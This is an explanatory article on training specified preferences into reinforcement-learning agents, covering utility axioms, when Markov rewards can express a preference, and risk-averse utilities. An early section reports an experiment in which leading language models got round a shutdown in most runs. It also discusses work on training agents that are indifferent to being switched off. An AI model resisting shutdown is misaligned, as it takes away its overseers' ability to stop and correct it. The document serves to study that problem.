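# Training agents with specified preferences through reinforcement learning

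## What it means to train a preference into an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. When the agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high numbers become more frequent. Most work in the field takes the scoring rule as given and looks for ways to score higher. A smaller body of work starts with a designer who has decided what the agent should prefer: how it should rank outcomes, how much risk it should take, which goals come first, and which differences should not matter. The designer then has to find a scoring rule that fits these preferences, train the agent on it, and check whether the agent's choices show them.

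There are two main reasons to train a preference into an agent. The first is caution, because an agent that avoids gambles does less harm when its picture of the world is wrong. The second is control, because if an agent has picked up bad goals but does not resist being switched off, people can switch it off and try again. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) call this a second line of defence, and hope it will hold even if the agent's other goals come out wrong.

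Researchers disagree about how badly that defence is needed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad replies that nothing harmful was at stake, that a plain instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% or less in two of those three models (the third stayed at 72%), and that other researchers removed the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to shut down. The experiment is thin evidence for a coming catastrophe, but it is a fair reason to want the disposition trained in, so that it does not depend on the wording of a prompt.

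### Reinforcement learning in a small grid

Many of the experiments use gridworlds, small boards of squares that the agent crosses one step at a time. One board from Thornley and colleagues illustrates most of the issues. It has walls, three coins worth 1, 2 and 3, and a button that the agent presses by stepping on it. An episode, meaning one run through the board, lasts four timesteps, and pressing the button adds four more. The agent can collect the coin worth 2 within four timesteps, but it has to press the button before it can collect the coin worth 3.

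The standard vocabulary fits this board easily. The *state* is the situation at a given timestep, which the agent receives as six numbers: its two coordinates, one number for each coin (1 if the coin is still there, 0 if not) and one for the button. The *actions* are up, down, left and right. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The *reward* is the number that the agent gets at each step. Under the ordinary scheme it equals the value of a coin on the step when the agent picks it up, and 0 on every other step. Such a reward is called Markov, because it depends only on the current state and action and not on earlier history. The *return* is the sum of rewards over the episode, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

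G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Thornley and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.95. In the comparison least favourable to pressing the button, the agent could take the coin worth 2 on its first step but would reach the coin worth 3 only on its eighth. The first coin then contributes 2 to the return and the second contributes 3 × 0.95⁷, or about 2.10, so pressing the button still gives the higher return. At γ = 0.9, the second coin contributes only 1.43, and the agent does better by taking the nearer coin. Choosing the discount factor therefore means choosing how patient the agent should be.

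Each agent began with a policy that gave every direction a probability of 0.25. After each episode, the learning algorithm, REINFORCE, raised the probability of the agent's moves according to the return that followed them. Moving at random, an agent occasionally pressed the button and sometimes went on to reach the bigger coin. Those episodes had higher returns, so the moves that led to the coin became more likely, which produced more such episodes. After 131,072 episodes, the agents trained on ordinary reward pressed the button with probability close to 1 and went on to collect the coin worth 3. They received no reward for lasting longer, but they needed a longer episode to reach the bigger coin.

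### Orderings, utilities and four axioms

A preference relation specifies which of any two options the agent prefers, if either. If these comparisons rank all the options from worst to best, with ties allowed, the relation is an ordering. A *utility function* assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. When every outcome is certain, only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 represents the same preferences as 1, 2, 300.

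When outcomes depend on chance, how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another matters as well as the order in which it ranks them, because it has to weigh a good chance of something decent against a small chance of something excellent. Its options are now *lotteries*. Demski, writing on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI-safety research, defines a lottery as either a plain outcome or a probability distribution over a finite set of lotteries.

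John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if an agent's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions, there is a utility function u for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery that gives outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ has expected utility Σ pᵢu(xᵢ). The conditions are easy to state using three outcomes from the grid: a long episode with the 3-coin, a short one with the 2-coin, and a short one with the 1-coin.

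- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or rates them exactly equal. It must have some verdict on the long episode with the 3-coin against the short one with the 2-coin.
- Transitivity: preferences carry through. An agent that prefers the 3-coin to the 2-coin and the 2-coin to the 1-coin must prefer the 3-coin to the 1-coin.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that probabilities cannot offset it. If the 2-coin ranks between the other two, then some gamble between the 3-coin and the 1-coin is exactly as good as the 2-coin for sure. For an agent whose utility is coin value, that gamble is an even one.
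- Independence: mixing the same thing into both sides leaves the ranking alone. An agent that prefers the 3-coin to the 2-coin must also prefer a 50% chance of the 3-coin (otherwise nothing) to a 50% chance of the 2-coin (otherwise nothing).

In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, Lambert describes the theorem as what allows a designer to represent preferences as numbers, but warns that its assumptions fit people badly. People's preferences change over time, and the way a screen displays the options can change what they pick. A designer who specifies an artificial agent's preferences from scratch avoids some of these problems, because the numbers don't have to match any person's tastes. But utility still differs from reward. Utility applies to whole outcomes, while reward is given at each step, and some preferences over outcomes can't be broken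 down into Markov rewards.

The axioms can also be questioned as standards of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that a rational agent's judgments must meet certain standards, but that the agent need not have a judgment about every pair of options, as completeness requires. Most decision theorists make a weaker demand, that the agent could fill the gaps without violating the other axioms.

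### Other preferences for the same board

Pressing the button is the right behaviour if coins are all that counts. A designer might want something else.

Suppose the button jams one time in five, leaving an agent that tried it with nothing. Trying the button then yields 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average, more than the guaranteed 2, but a designer who wants a cautious agent would still prefer it to take the 2. One way to express this preference is to set utility equal to the square root of the coin value. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.8 × √3 ≈ 1.39, less than the sure coin's √2 ≈ 1.41. All four axioms still hold, since only the utility function has changed.

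A priority rule is more demanding. Suppose a route to the button crosses a square that the agent must avoid, however many coins it could collect. The designer wants the agent to compare coins only among routes that avoid the square. Such an agent would give up every coin to avoid even the smallest chance of stepping on the square. This preference violates continuity, because no gamble between "2-coin, square untouched" and "3-coin, square trodden on" is exactly as good as "no coin, square untouched".

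The preference might also depend on a request. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk than not eat it, but prefers to drop it once told to. The matching rule for the grid is to go for the 3-coin unless someone has asked the agent to stop, and in that case to leave the button alone. The six numbers the agent observes don't include requests, so no reward could train this rule on the original board. The designer would first have to add the request to the agent's observations.

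Thornley and colleagues wanted an agent with no preference about how long the episode lasts. They call this condition POST and train for it with a reward called DReST. The agent should sometimes press the button and sometimes not, and take the best coin available either way. Its preferences violate completeness, since it prefers the 2-coin to the 1-coin among short episodes but ranks neither against the long episode with the 3-coin. The missing rankings cannot be ties, because two options that both tie with a third must tie with each other.

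Such an agent's indifference lowers its score. If it presses the button half the time, it averages 2.5 coins, while the ordinary agent gets 3. Thorstad points out that the loss can be arbitrarily large. If pressing the button gives access to a coin worth 100, the indifferent agent averages 51 and the ordinary agent 100. Thornley and colleagues accept these lower scores deliberately, because an advanced agent that reliably picks the longer episode might also work to stay switched on.

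### Specification, reward and revealed preference

The *specified preference* is the ranking the designer intends. The reward is the set of numbers the designer uses in training to convey that ranking to the agent. The *revealed preference* is the ranking an observer infers from the trained agent's choices. All three coincide on the ordinary board with ordinary reward, but a small change is enough to make them differ.

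Suppose a designer wants the agent to leave the button alone and subtracts half a point for pressing it. Ignoring discounting, the long trip, which includes pressing the button, now gives a reward of 2.5, and the short trip gives 2. An agent that learns perfectly will therefore press the button, even though the designer ranks pressing last. A penalty of more than one point would fix the problem on this board but could still be too small on a board with a coin worth 5.

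An agent can also learn the wrong preference from a correct reward. Suppose the designer wants the agent to collect the 3-coin, but the agent finds the 2-coin early and settles into fetching it before it has pressed the button and reached the larger one. It will then make the short trip to the 2-coin every time, and an observer will infer a preference that the designer didn't intend and the reward doesn't favor. To keep their agents from settling too soon, Thornley and colleagues forced them to make random moves, at a rate that fell from one in two to one in a thousand over the first half of training. Even an agent that behaves perfectly on its training boards may pursue something else on a new one, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

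Observers can also misread choices. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the coin-and-button experiments to neural networks and to language models, which answered multiple-choice questions about when to be shut down. In an October 2026 update, the team acknowledged that the order of the answer options had driven part of the earlier language-model results, and reran those experiments with the order randomized. If the long episode is always option (a), a model that tends to pick (a) looks the same as one that prefers long episodes. A choice is evidence of a preference between outcomes only if the agent still makes it when everything else is varied.

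### The behavioural sense of "preference"

These experiments define preference only by choice. Thornley and colleagues say that an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X over Y, and that it lacks a preference between them if and only if it would choose stochastically. They set aside other meanings of the word, such as feeling happier at the prospect of X, representing X as more rewarding, or judging X to be better. They define preference this way partly because economists and decision theorists often do, and partly because someone worried about shutdown cares first about what the agent does. They add that the definition matches ordinary talk, since a person who picks X over Y only six times in ten does not seem to prefer X.

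Some authors say instead that an agent lacks a preference when it sticks with the status quo. Cullen and colleagues object that some choices have no well-defined status quo. In the grid, for example, an agent on the square beside the button can step on the button or walk past it, and neither option is the status quo.

The definition by random choice is awkward too, because read strictly it implies that an agent that presses the button 99 times in 100 has no preference. The experimenters therefore also measure the degree of preference, using the entropy of the agent's choice of episode length, which is 0 bits if it always picks the same length and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two. Thornley and colleagues' ordinary agents averaged 0.199 bits, about what a 97-to-3 split would give. Under the strict definition they do not quite prefer the long episode, though in the everyday sense they clearly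 do. The ordinary neural-network agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* scored 0.000 on boards that they had not seen in training, so the strict definition poses little difficulty in their case.

Philosophers mostly use the word "preference" differently. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a kind of judgment that explains choices and is not identical with them. This difference matters little for the simplest agents. A REINFORCE agent of the kind that Thornley and colleagues trained is a table of action probabilities, with one row for each state. Its preference for the 3-coin is a pattern in that table, and there is no further judgment behind the pattern.

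In language models, there might be more to a preference than a pattern of choices, and the choices alone do not settle whether there is. Cullen and colleagues print sample answers from a small model that they trained to have no preference about episode length. The model gave its choice first and its reason afterwards. In one answer it pressed the button because that led to the more valuable coin. In another it declined because pressing would bring no immediate advantage, and in a third it went for the lesser coin partly because that coin was "smaller in value". These explanations contradict one another, but the set of choices is what the training aimed at, and the behavioural definition counts only the choices. The same choices could equally come from a model that no longer favours either episode length or from one that has learned to vary its answers to questions in this format.

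## Checking whether a reward can express the preference

After writing down a preference, a designer should check whether any reward fits it before training an agent. If none does, a better learning algorithm only brings the agent closer to the wrong behaviour. Much of the field assumed that such a reward always exists. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, from 2004, holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups worked out when this is true of Markov rewards, and papers from 2025 and 2026 have built on their results.

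### Three ways to state a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through reward alone. Alice can state her task in one of three forms:

- A set of acceptable policies. Every policy is either good enough or not.
- A partial ordering of policies. Alice can call some policies excellent, some passable and some terrible, and leave others unranked.
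- A partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. This form suits tasks such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least get to the halfway point within twenty".

A reward expresses the task in a given environment if its returns match Alice's ranking. Policies are compared by their expected return from the starting state. Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, which pick one fixed action in each state, and they treat the discount factor as part of the environment. They don't consider learning, so a reward can pass this test and still be very hard to learn from.

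A single deterministic policy is always easy to express. The designer gives a reward of 0 for the prescribed action in each state and −1 for any other action. But Skalse and Abate (2023) argue in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that making the desired policy optimal is too weak a standard, because training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment. The designer instead gets a suboptimal policy, so the reward also has to rank suboptimal policies correctly.

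### A preference that no Markov reward fits

The smallest example of a preference that no reward can express has two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. Alice wants Bob to choose different actions in the two states and doesn't care which action he takes in which state. Policy 12 takes action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, and the other policies are named the same way. Alice accepts 12 and 21 and rejects 11 and 22.

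Suppose Bob acts once on the left, once on the right, and then stops. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for the two actions on the left, and b₁ and b₂ the rewards on the right. The four returns are:

- 12: a₁ + γb₂
- 21: a₂ + γb₁
- 11: a₁ + γb₁
- 22: a₂ + γb₂

The returns of 12 and 21 add up to a₁ + a₂ + γ(b₁ + b₂), and so do the returns of 11 and 22. If Alice's two policies both had higher returns than the other two, their returns would have a larger sum. The sums are equal, so no choice of the four rewards works.

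In an environment that goes on for longer, an optimal policy must pick, in every state it reaches, an action with the highest value, counting the reward now and the best that Bob can get afterwards. These values are the same whichever optimal policy Bob follows. So if 12 and 21 are both optimal, actions 1 and 2 must tie for best both on the left and on the right. Bob can then choose either action in each state, so all four policies are optimal. Abel and colleagues add that Alice can't avoid this by changing the discount factor or the way actions lead from state to state.

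No Markov reward can express the instruction to keep moving across a grid in one direction, whichever it is. Any reward that makes all four straight-line policies optimal makes zigzagging optimal too. Skalse and Abate prove the general result that a policy is optimal under a Markov reward exactly when it chooses only from a fixed set of best actions in each state, whether or not it chooses at random. So no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors equally often the only optimal policy, since always playing rock would score just as well. This is a problem for anyone who, like Thornley and colleagues, wants an agent to press the button in some episodes and not in others.

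The 2021 theorem establishes only that some finite environments contain an inexpressible set of policies. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) summarizes it as if every finite environment did, but that stronger claim is false. In an environment with one state, for example, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest can express any set of acceptable policies.

A reward can sometimes express a preference if the requirement is weakened slightly. Suppose Alice rejects only policy 22. If she requires 11, 12 and 21 to tie for best, then a₁ = a₂ and b₁ = b₂, so 22 ties with them. But if she only requires all three to beat 22, she can give a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. A designer should therefore require a tie only if the acceptable policies need to be equally good.

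### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists. For each policy, the algorithms compute how often Bob can expect to take each action in each state, discounting later occasions. The policy's return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies. Every requirement that one policy beat another is then a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a standard linear-programming solver can look for the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin. If the widest margin is zero, no reward expresses the task.

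For a set of acceptable policies, the solver can skip most comparisons. It only has to make the acceptable policies beat their unacceptable neighbours, meaning those that differ from an acceptable policy in a single state. Any other unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and it must pass through one of these neighbours on the way. The neighbour is at least as good as the policy where the path began, so any acceptable policy that beats the neighbour also beats that policy.

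The running time is polynomial, but it depends partly on the number of policies Alice lists. Four states and three actions give 81 deterministic policies, while twenty states and four actions give about 1.1 trillion, too many for anyone to write down a complete ordering. Alice must also know exactly how the environment responds to each action, and be free to use any real numbers as rewards. If she must choose rewards from a finite list, deciding whether an ordering of policies is expressible becomes NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known.

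A designer who is unsure of the environment can pool the inequalities from several candidate environments and look for one reward that satisfies them all. Such a reward may not exist, even if each environment has a suitable reward of its own. In an example from Abel and colleagues, Bob moves from a starting state to one of two further states with equal probability. In one environment, action 1 then keeps him where he is and action 2 moves him to the other state. In the second environment, these effects are swapped. Alice wants Bob to take action 1 in the first of the two states and action 2 in the second. Doing so keeps him in the first state in one environment and in the second state in the other, so no reward based only on his state can be right for both. Rewarding Bob directly for the prescribed actions would work in both environments, although Abel and colleagues suspect that similar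 failures exist for rewards of that kind.

The paper tested how common inexpressible tasks are by running the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting. By default, the environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set held two policies. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward. The expressible share fell as the sets grew and their policies became less alike, and it was clearly higher when acceptable policies did not have to tie. The paper warns that these trends may be particular to its environments. Random sets are also a poor stand-in for real specifications, since the policies a designer finds acceptable usually have something in common. The experiment therefore shows that inexpressible tasks are not limited to contrived cases, but it doesn't measure how often a real designer would run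 into one.

A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the solver produced. The environment was a textbook grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. Alice accepted only two policies, both cautious: next to the fire, they steered away from it and relied on slips to make progress. With the solver's reward, Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, quickly found one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour, because that reward conveys a different task.

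### The fifth axiom

Counterexamples show that some preferences can't be expressed by a Markov reward, but they don't show in general which ones. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact condition for when a Markov reward can express a preference. The paper considers preferences over lotteries of histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. If these preferences obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u over whole histories. The reward for each step can then be defined as the change in utility when that step is added to the history. However, this reward depends on the entire past, so computing it may require perfect memory.

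To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom that they call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, let A and B be two possible continuations, and let t·A be the history that begins with t and goes on with A. Written in terms of utility, the axiom requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. Putting a step in front of two continuations may shrink the difference between them, but it may not reverse it, and it must shrink all such differences by the same factor. With γ(t) = 1, an agent facing a fair coin toss between A and B would not care which of them the extra step delayed.

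The reward follows in two lines. Let B be the empty history, give it utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t on its own. The axiom becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). Applying this again to the first step of A, and so on to the end, gives

u = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

which is the ordinary return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. The converse also holds, so a preference fits a Markov reward in this sense if and only if it satisfies all five axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had come close with a condition that is easier to remember: putting the same step in front of two options never changes which one the agent prefers. Bowling and colleagues prove that their own axiom is equivalent, given the other four, once γ(t) may exceed 1.

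The two-state task fails this condition. Alice prefers action 2 on the right after taking action 1 on the left, but prefers action 1 on the right after taking action 2 on the left, so the difference in utility between the two continuations would have to be both positive and negative. To apply the axiom, a designer can ask whether anything that happened earlier could change how the agent should rank what comes next. If it could, the current state must include that information for a Markov reward to express the preference.

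Other preferences violate independence and continuity, two of the original four axioms. Suppose the designer of the coin board wants as many coins as possible, provided that the agent steps on a forbidden square no more than 0.5 times on average. Plan A collects the 1-coin and avoids the square. Plan B collects the 3-coin and steps on the square once, so B exceeds the cap and A is better. Now suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the agent carries out its plan or does nothing. B then averages 0.5 steps on the square, which is allowed, and 1.5 in coins against A's 0.5, so B is better. Mixing each plan with the same alternative has reversed their ranking, which independence forbids. A plan that sits exactly at the cap violates continuity, because even a tiny added chance of another forbidden step makes it unacceptable. Bowling and colleagues make the same two points about constrained goals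 in general.

Abel and colleagues give another counterexample that breaks none of the axioms. Alice prefers one policy to another although the two differ only in a state that Bob never reaches. This preference violates Bowling and colleagues' assumption that policies matter only through the histories they produce. Few designers will want to keep such a preference unless they expect Bob to reach that state after all.

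### Several goals, risk and what the agent could do

The five axioms are awkward to apply to someone's actual goal. Skalse and Abate instead examined which goals in each of three families a Markov reward can express. To express a goal, the reward must rank all policies correctly or, for risk-sensitive goals, all trajectories.

Skalse and Abate's first family has several rewards and a rule for trading them off. The rule might give one reward strict priority over another, maximize the smallest of the expected returns, or maximize one return once another has reached a threshold. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the rule's ranking only if the rule is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum, w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ, where Jᵢ is the expected return under reward i. None of these example rules meets that condition, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

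The proof represents each policy by the same discounted frequencies that Abel and colleagues give their solver. Every Jᵢ is a linear function of these frequencies, and so is the return under any single reward meant to replace the Jᵢ. Two policies that tie on every Jᵢ must also tie under the single reward. This must hold across the whole space of frequencies, because small changes to a policy's probabilities can move the frequencies in every direction the environment allows. The return under the single reward must therefore be a weighted sum of the Jᵢ, since a linear function that depends only on k other linear functions is a weighted sum of them. Skalse and Abate compare this result to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under similar conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

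Weights can still be useful despite the theorem. On one known board, a large enough penalty for the forbidden square can rank the right policy first, even though the ranking of the other policies is wrong. The designer then depends on training finding that policy and on the board staying the same.

Skalse and Abate show that, when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, a designer cannot turn a Markov reward with return G₁ into a cautious one whose return is a concave function of G₁, such as its logarithm. Any Markov reward that ranks all trajectories the same way has a return of the form a + bG₁, with b positive, which leaves the attitude to risk unchanged.

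The idea of the proof is clearest at γ = 0.5, where successive timesteps have weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on. An agent that switches freely between two state–action pairs can divide the total weight of 2 between them in any proportion, just as binary digits can represent any number. Trajectories therefore exist at every point between the two extremes, and the same is true for larger γ. Two returns that rank all trajectories alike must tie on the same trajectories. Since both are linear in the weights, they can differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. When γ is below 0.5, some proportions are impossible, and Skalse and Abate don't know whether the result still holds, though γ is almost always higher in practice.

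This theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those the environment makes impossible. If each state can be reached by only one route, the restriction disappears and the return can be any function of G₁. Skalse and Abate set this case aside because building such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward doesn't carry over to other environments. The main remedy relies on this same case.

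The last family, called modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, "always be able to get back to the start" requires only that the agent keep the option of returning, whether or not it returns. An ordinary reward can express this in any one environment, because the designer can list the squares with no way back and penalize each of them. But no single reward can express a modal task in every environment, unless the modal wording makes no real difference. This follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the result is mainly of practical interest. The designer would have to draw up a new list for every board, which is the sort of work that reinforcement learning should spare them.

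Skalse and Abate sketch an alternative in which the agent learns a second set of values, which estimate how well it could get back to the starting state from each state if it tried. The main reward depends on these estimates and drops to zero in states from which the agent cannot return. Skalse and Abate did not build or test this method.

### Putting the history into the state

The designer can fix many of these failures by recording in the state whatever past information the right choice depends on. A reward based only on the current state can then take that information into account. In the two-state task, a single extra bit recording which action Bob took on the left is enough. The reward on the right is 1 if his new action differs from the recorded one and 0 if it doesn't. Bob has to see the bit too, or he can't act on it.

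A reward can express caution about the total in the same way, if the state includes a running total instead of the bit. The coin board doesn't need a running total added, because its state already shows which coins are gone. If the designer wants utility to be the square root of the total value collected, then, ignoring discounting, the reward for each coin should be the square root of the new total minus the square root of the old one. Collecting the 1-coin and then the 3-coin gives rewards of 1 and 1, which add up to √4. Rewarding the square root of each coin's value separately would give 1 + √3, or about 2.73, and an agent trained on that would be cautious about single coins but not about the total. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which also covers sequences in which coins reappear after the agent has taken them.

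Recording the full history in the state makes the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the episode, because S states and A actions allow as many as (SA)ʰ trajectories of length h. An agent on the coin board picks one of four moves at each of up to eight timesteps, so there are 65,536 possible eight-move sequences. If Thornley and colleagues had kept a separate table row for every history, their 131,072 training episodes would have covered each complete eight-move history about twice on average, even if every episode had run to eight steps and the moves had been random. With sixteen timesteps, there would be over four billion sequences.

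The designer therefore wants the shortest summary that still determines the ranking. One yes-or-no fact at most doubles the number of states, and three such facts multiply it by at most eight. A *reward machine* keeps such a summary systematically. It is a small automaton that changes its internal state when certain events occur and gives reward according to that state. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an environment with two states and two actions, much like Alice's, and an ordering of policies that reward machines can produce and Markov rewards can't. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "eventually" and "always", can produce it too. But the same paper gives another ordering that an ordinary Markov reward can produce and temporal logic can't, so a language that looks more expressive is not always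 the safer choice.

Another remedy keeps the state as it is and uses more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some list of Markov rewards can characterize it. In Alice's task, one reward could count uses of action 1 and the other uses of action 2, with an acceptable policy scoring at least 1 on each. Policies 12 and 21 pass, while 11 and 22 each score zero on one count. The guarantee covers only deterministic policies. If Bob tosses a coin to choose between 11 and 22, he averages 1 on both counts and passes, but he never does what Alice wants.

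More memory also doesn't help if the preference breaks one of the original four axioms. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that maximizes its average return minus a penalty on variance. The agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses 0 or 1. With a penalty of 3 per unit of variance, it should choose the opposite of what it received, which guarantees a total of 1. Always choosing 1 averages 1.5, but the variance of 0.25 lowers the score to 0.75. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and propose adding the first reward to the state.

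That lets the agent make the right choice here, but the preference still violates independence. It ranks a sure 2 above a sure 1, yet it ranks a fair coin toss between 2 and 0, which scores 1 − 3 = −2, below a toss between 1 and 0, which scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. No reward can represent that reversal as an expected sum, however much information the state includes. A designer who wants a cautious agent will find a concave utility easier to use than a variance penalty.

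### Preferences with no reward behind them

The papers from 2021 to 2023 mostly study whether a reward can match one coherent ranking. More recent papers relax that setup. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the continuity assumption and characterizes the preferences that need a list of rewards in strict order of priority. Abel and Ho point to work by Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues, also from 2025, in which the agent tracks its return so far and can pursue goals such as keeping the total within a range.

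*A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) assumes no underlying reward. It starts with a person who compares trajectories but may be unable to compare some of them. A single number per trajectory can't represent this preference, because any two numbers are comparable. It can be represented by giving each trajectory a list of numbers and counting one trajectory as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on every number. On the coin board, suppose the short episode with the 1-coin has the pair (1, 2), the short episode with the 2-coin has (2, 3), and the long episode with the 3-coin has (3, 1). The 2-coin episode is better than the 1-coin episode on both numbers, and the long episode is comparable with neither.

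Two numbers are enough here, but finding the shortest list that works is NP-hard in general. Drago and colleagues offer a faster method that may produce a longer list than necessary. Its running time is polynomial in the number of trajectories, which grows exponentially with episode length. They also show how to approximate the resulting utilities with Markov rewards, and they give a bound on the error. Even with a perfect list, there will be many policies that no other policy beats on every number at once, and the list doesn't determine which of them the agent should follow.

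People can also supply preferences that are inconsistent when taken together. In an example from *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the pooled judgments favour response A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by two to one. Three people with consistent individual rankings can produce this result if they rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB from best to worst. No reward can match all three majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. More data from the same three people wouldn't help. Before choosing a reward, the designer has to decide whose ranking counts or how to combine the rankings.

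### From preference to remedy

| Preference | What it breaks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose different actions in two states, or keep to one direction | Temporal γ-indifference | Record the earlier choice in the state, or use a reward machine |
| Caution about the total, through a concave utility | Temporal γ-indifference | Add the running total to the state |
| Penalty on the variance of the return | Independence, and often temporal γ-indifference | A risk-sensitive algorithm, or a concave utility instead |
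| Strict priority of one goal over another | Continuity | A list of rewards in order of priority |
| Cap on average harm | Independence and continuity | An algorithm for constrained problems |
| Best result on whichever goal is going worst | Independence | A multi-objective algorithm |
| Act at random in fixed proportions | Independence, since the mixture must beat each pure option | A reward that depends on what the agent did in earlier episodes |
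| No ranking between some outcomes | Completeness | A list of utilities, plus a rule for choosing among unbeaten policies |
| Pooled judgments that form a cycle | Transitivity | Settle how to combine the judgments first |
| Keep an option open | The assumption that only actual histories matter | A separate reward for each environment, or learned estimates of what the agent could do |
| Act on a request that the agent can't observe | The assumption that the state holds all relevant information | Add the request to the agent's observations |
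| Prefer one policy to another that differs only in an unreachable state | The assumption that policies matter only through their histories | Drop the preference, or start some episodes in that state |

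## Training attitudes to risk and priorities among goals

A designer who wants a cautious agent can keep each coin's value the same and score each episode by a concave function of its total return, such as the square root, which rises more and more slowly as the return grows. A guaranteed 5 points then has a utility of √5, or about 2.24. An even chance of 0 or 12 points has an expected utility of ½√0 + ½√12, or about 1.73, so the agent takes the 5 points even though the gamble averages 6. It would choose any guaranteed amount above 3 points over the gamble, since √3 equals the gamble's expected utility.

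The reward has to be the square root of the coins' total value, not the sum of each coin's square root. With the root applied to each coin, four coins worth 1 each earn a reward of 4 and a single coin worth 9 earns 3, so the agent chooses the small coins. Applying the root to the totals gives rewards of 2 and 3, so the agent chooses the large coin.

### Why the agent needs its running total

If the reward at each step is the change in √total, and the running total is added to the state, the rewards add up to the right sum. The agent also needs the total to choose well. If it already has w points when it meets the same offer, a sure 5 or an even chance of 0 or 12, it has to compare √(w + 5) with ½√w + ½√(w + 12).

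An agent with no points should take the sure 5. With 4 points, it should be indifferent, because both options have an expected utility of exactly 3. With 13 points, it should take the gamble, which has an expected utility of 4.30 against 4.24 for the sure 5. The board and the offer look the same in all three cases, so an agent that can't see its total has to respond the same way each time and will get some cases wrong.

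### Exponential utility

Exponential utility avoids this problem. Its formula is u(x) = −e^(−αx), where a larger α means more caution. For an agent that already holds w points,

E[e^(−α(w + x))] = e^(−αw) × E[e^(−αx)]

The factor e^(−αw) multiplies every option's expected utility equally, so it never changes which option is best. With α = 0.1, the expected value of e^(−αx) is 0.61 for the sure 5 and 0.65 for the gamble. Lower is better because u has a minus sign, so the agent takes the sure 5 whether it holds 0, 4 or 13 points. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. Among utility functions that rise with the total, only linear and exponential ones have this property.

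Exponential utility also satisfies Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, as long as no step loses points. Adding 1 to the formula, which changes no choices, gives

1 − e^(−α(r + x)) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr) × (1 − e^(−αx))

The designer can therefore give a reward of 1 − e^(−αr) for a step that earns r and multiply all later rewards by e^(−αr). With α = 0.1, a coin worth 5 gives a reward of 0.39 and reduces all later rewards to 61% of what they would otherwise be. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem against cautious Markov rewards, which assumes a fixed discount factor, because the discount here varies with what the agent collects. If the designer also wants ordinary discounting over time, a point earned at timestep t counts as only γᵗ points. The agent then needs to know the timestep, but still doesn't need to know its total.

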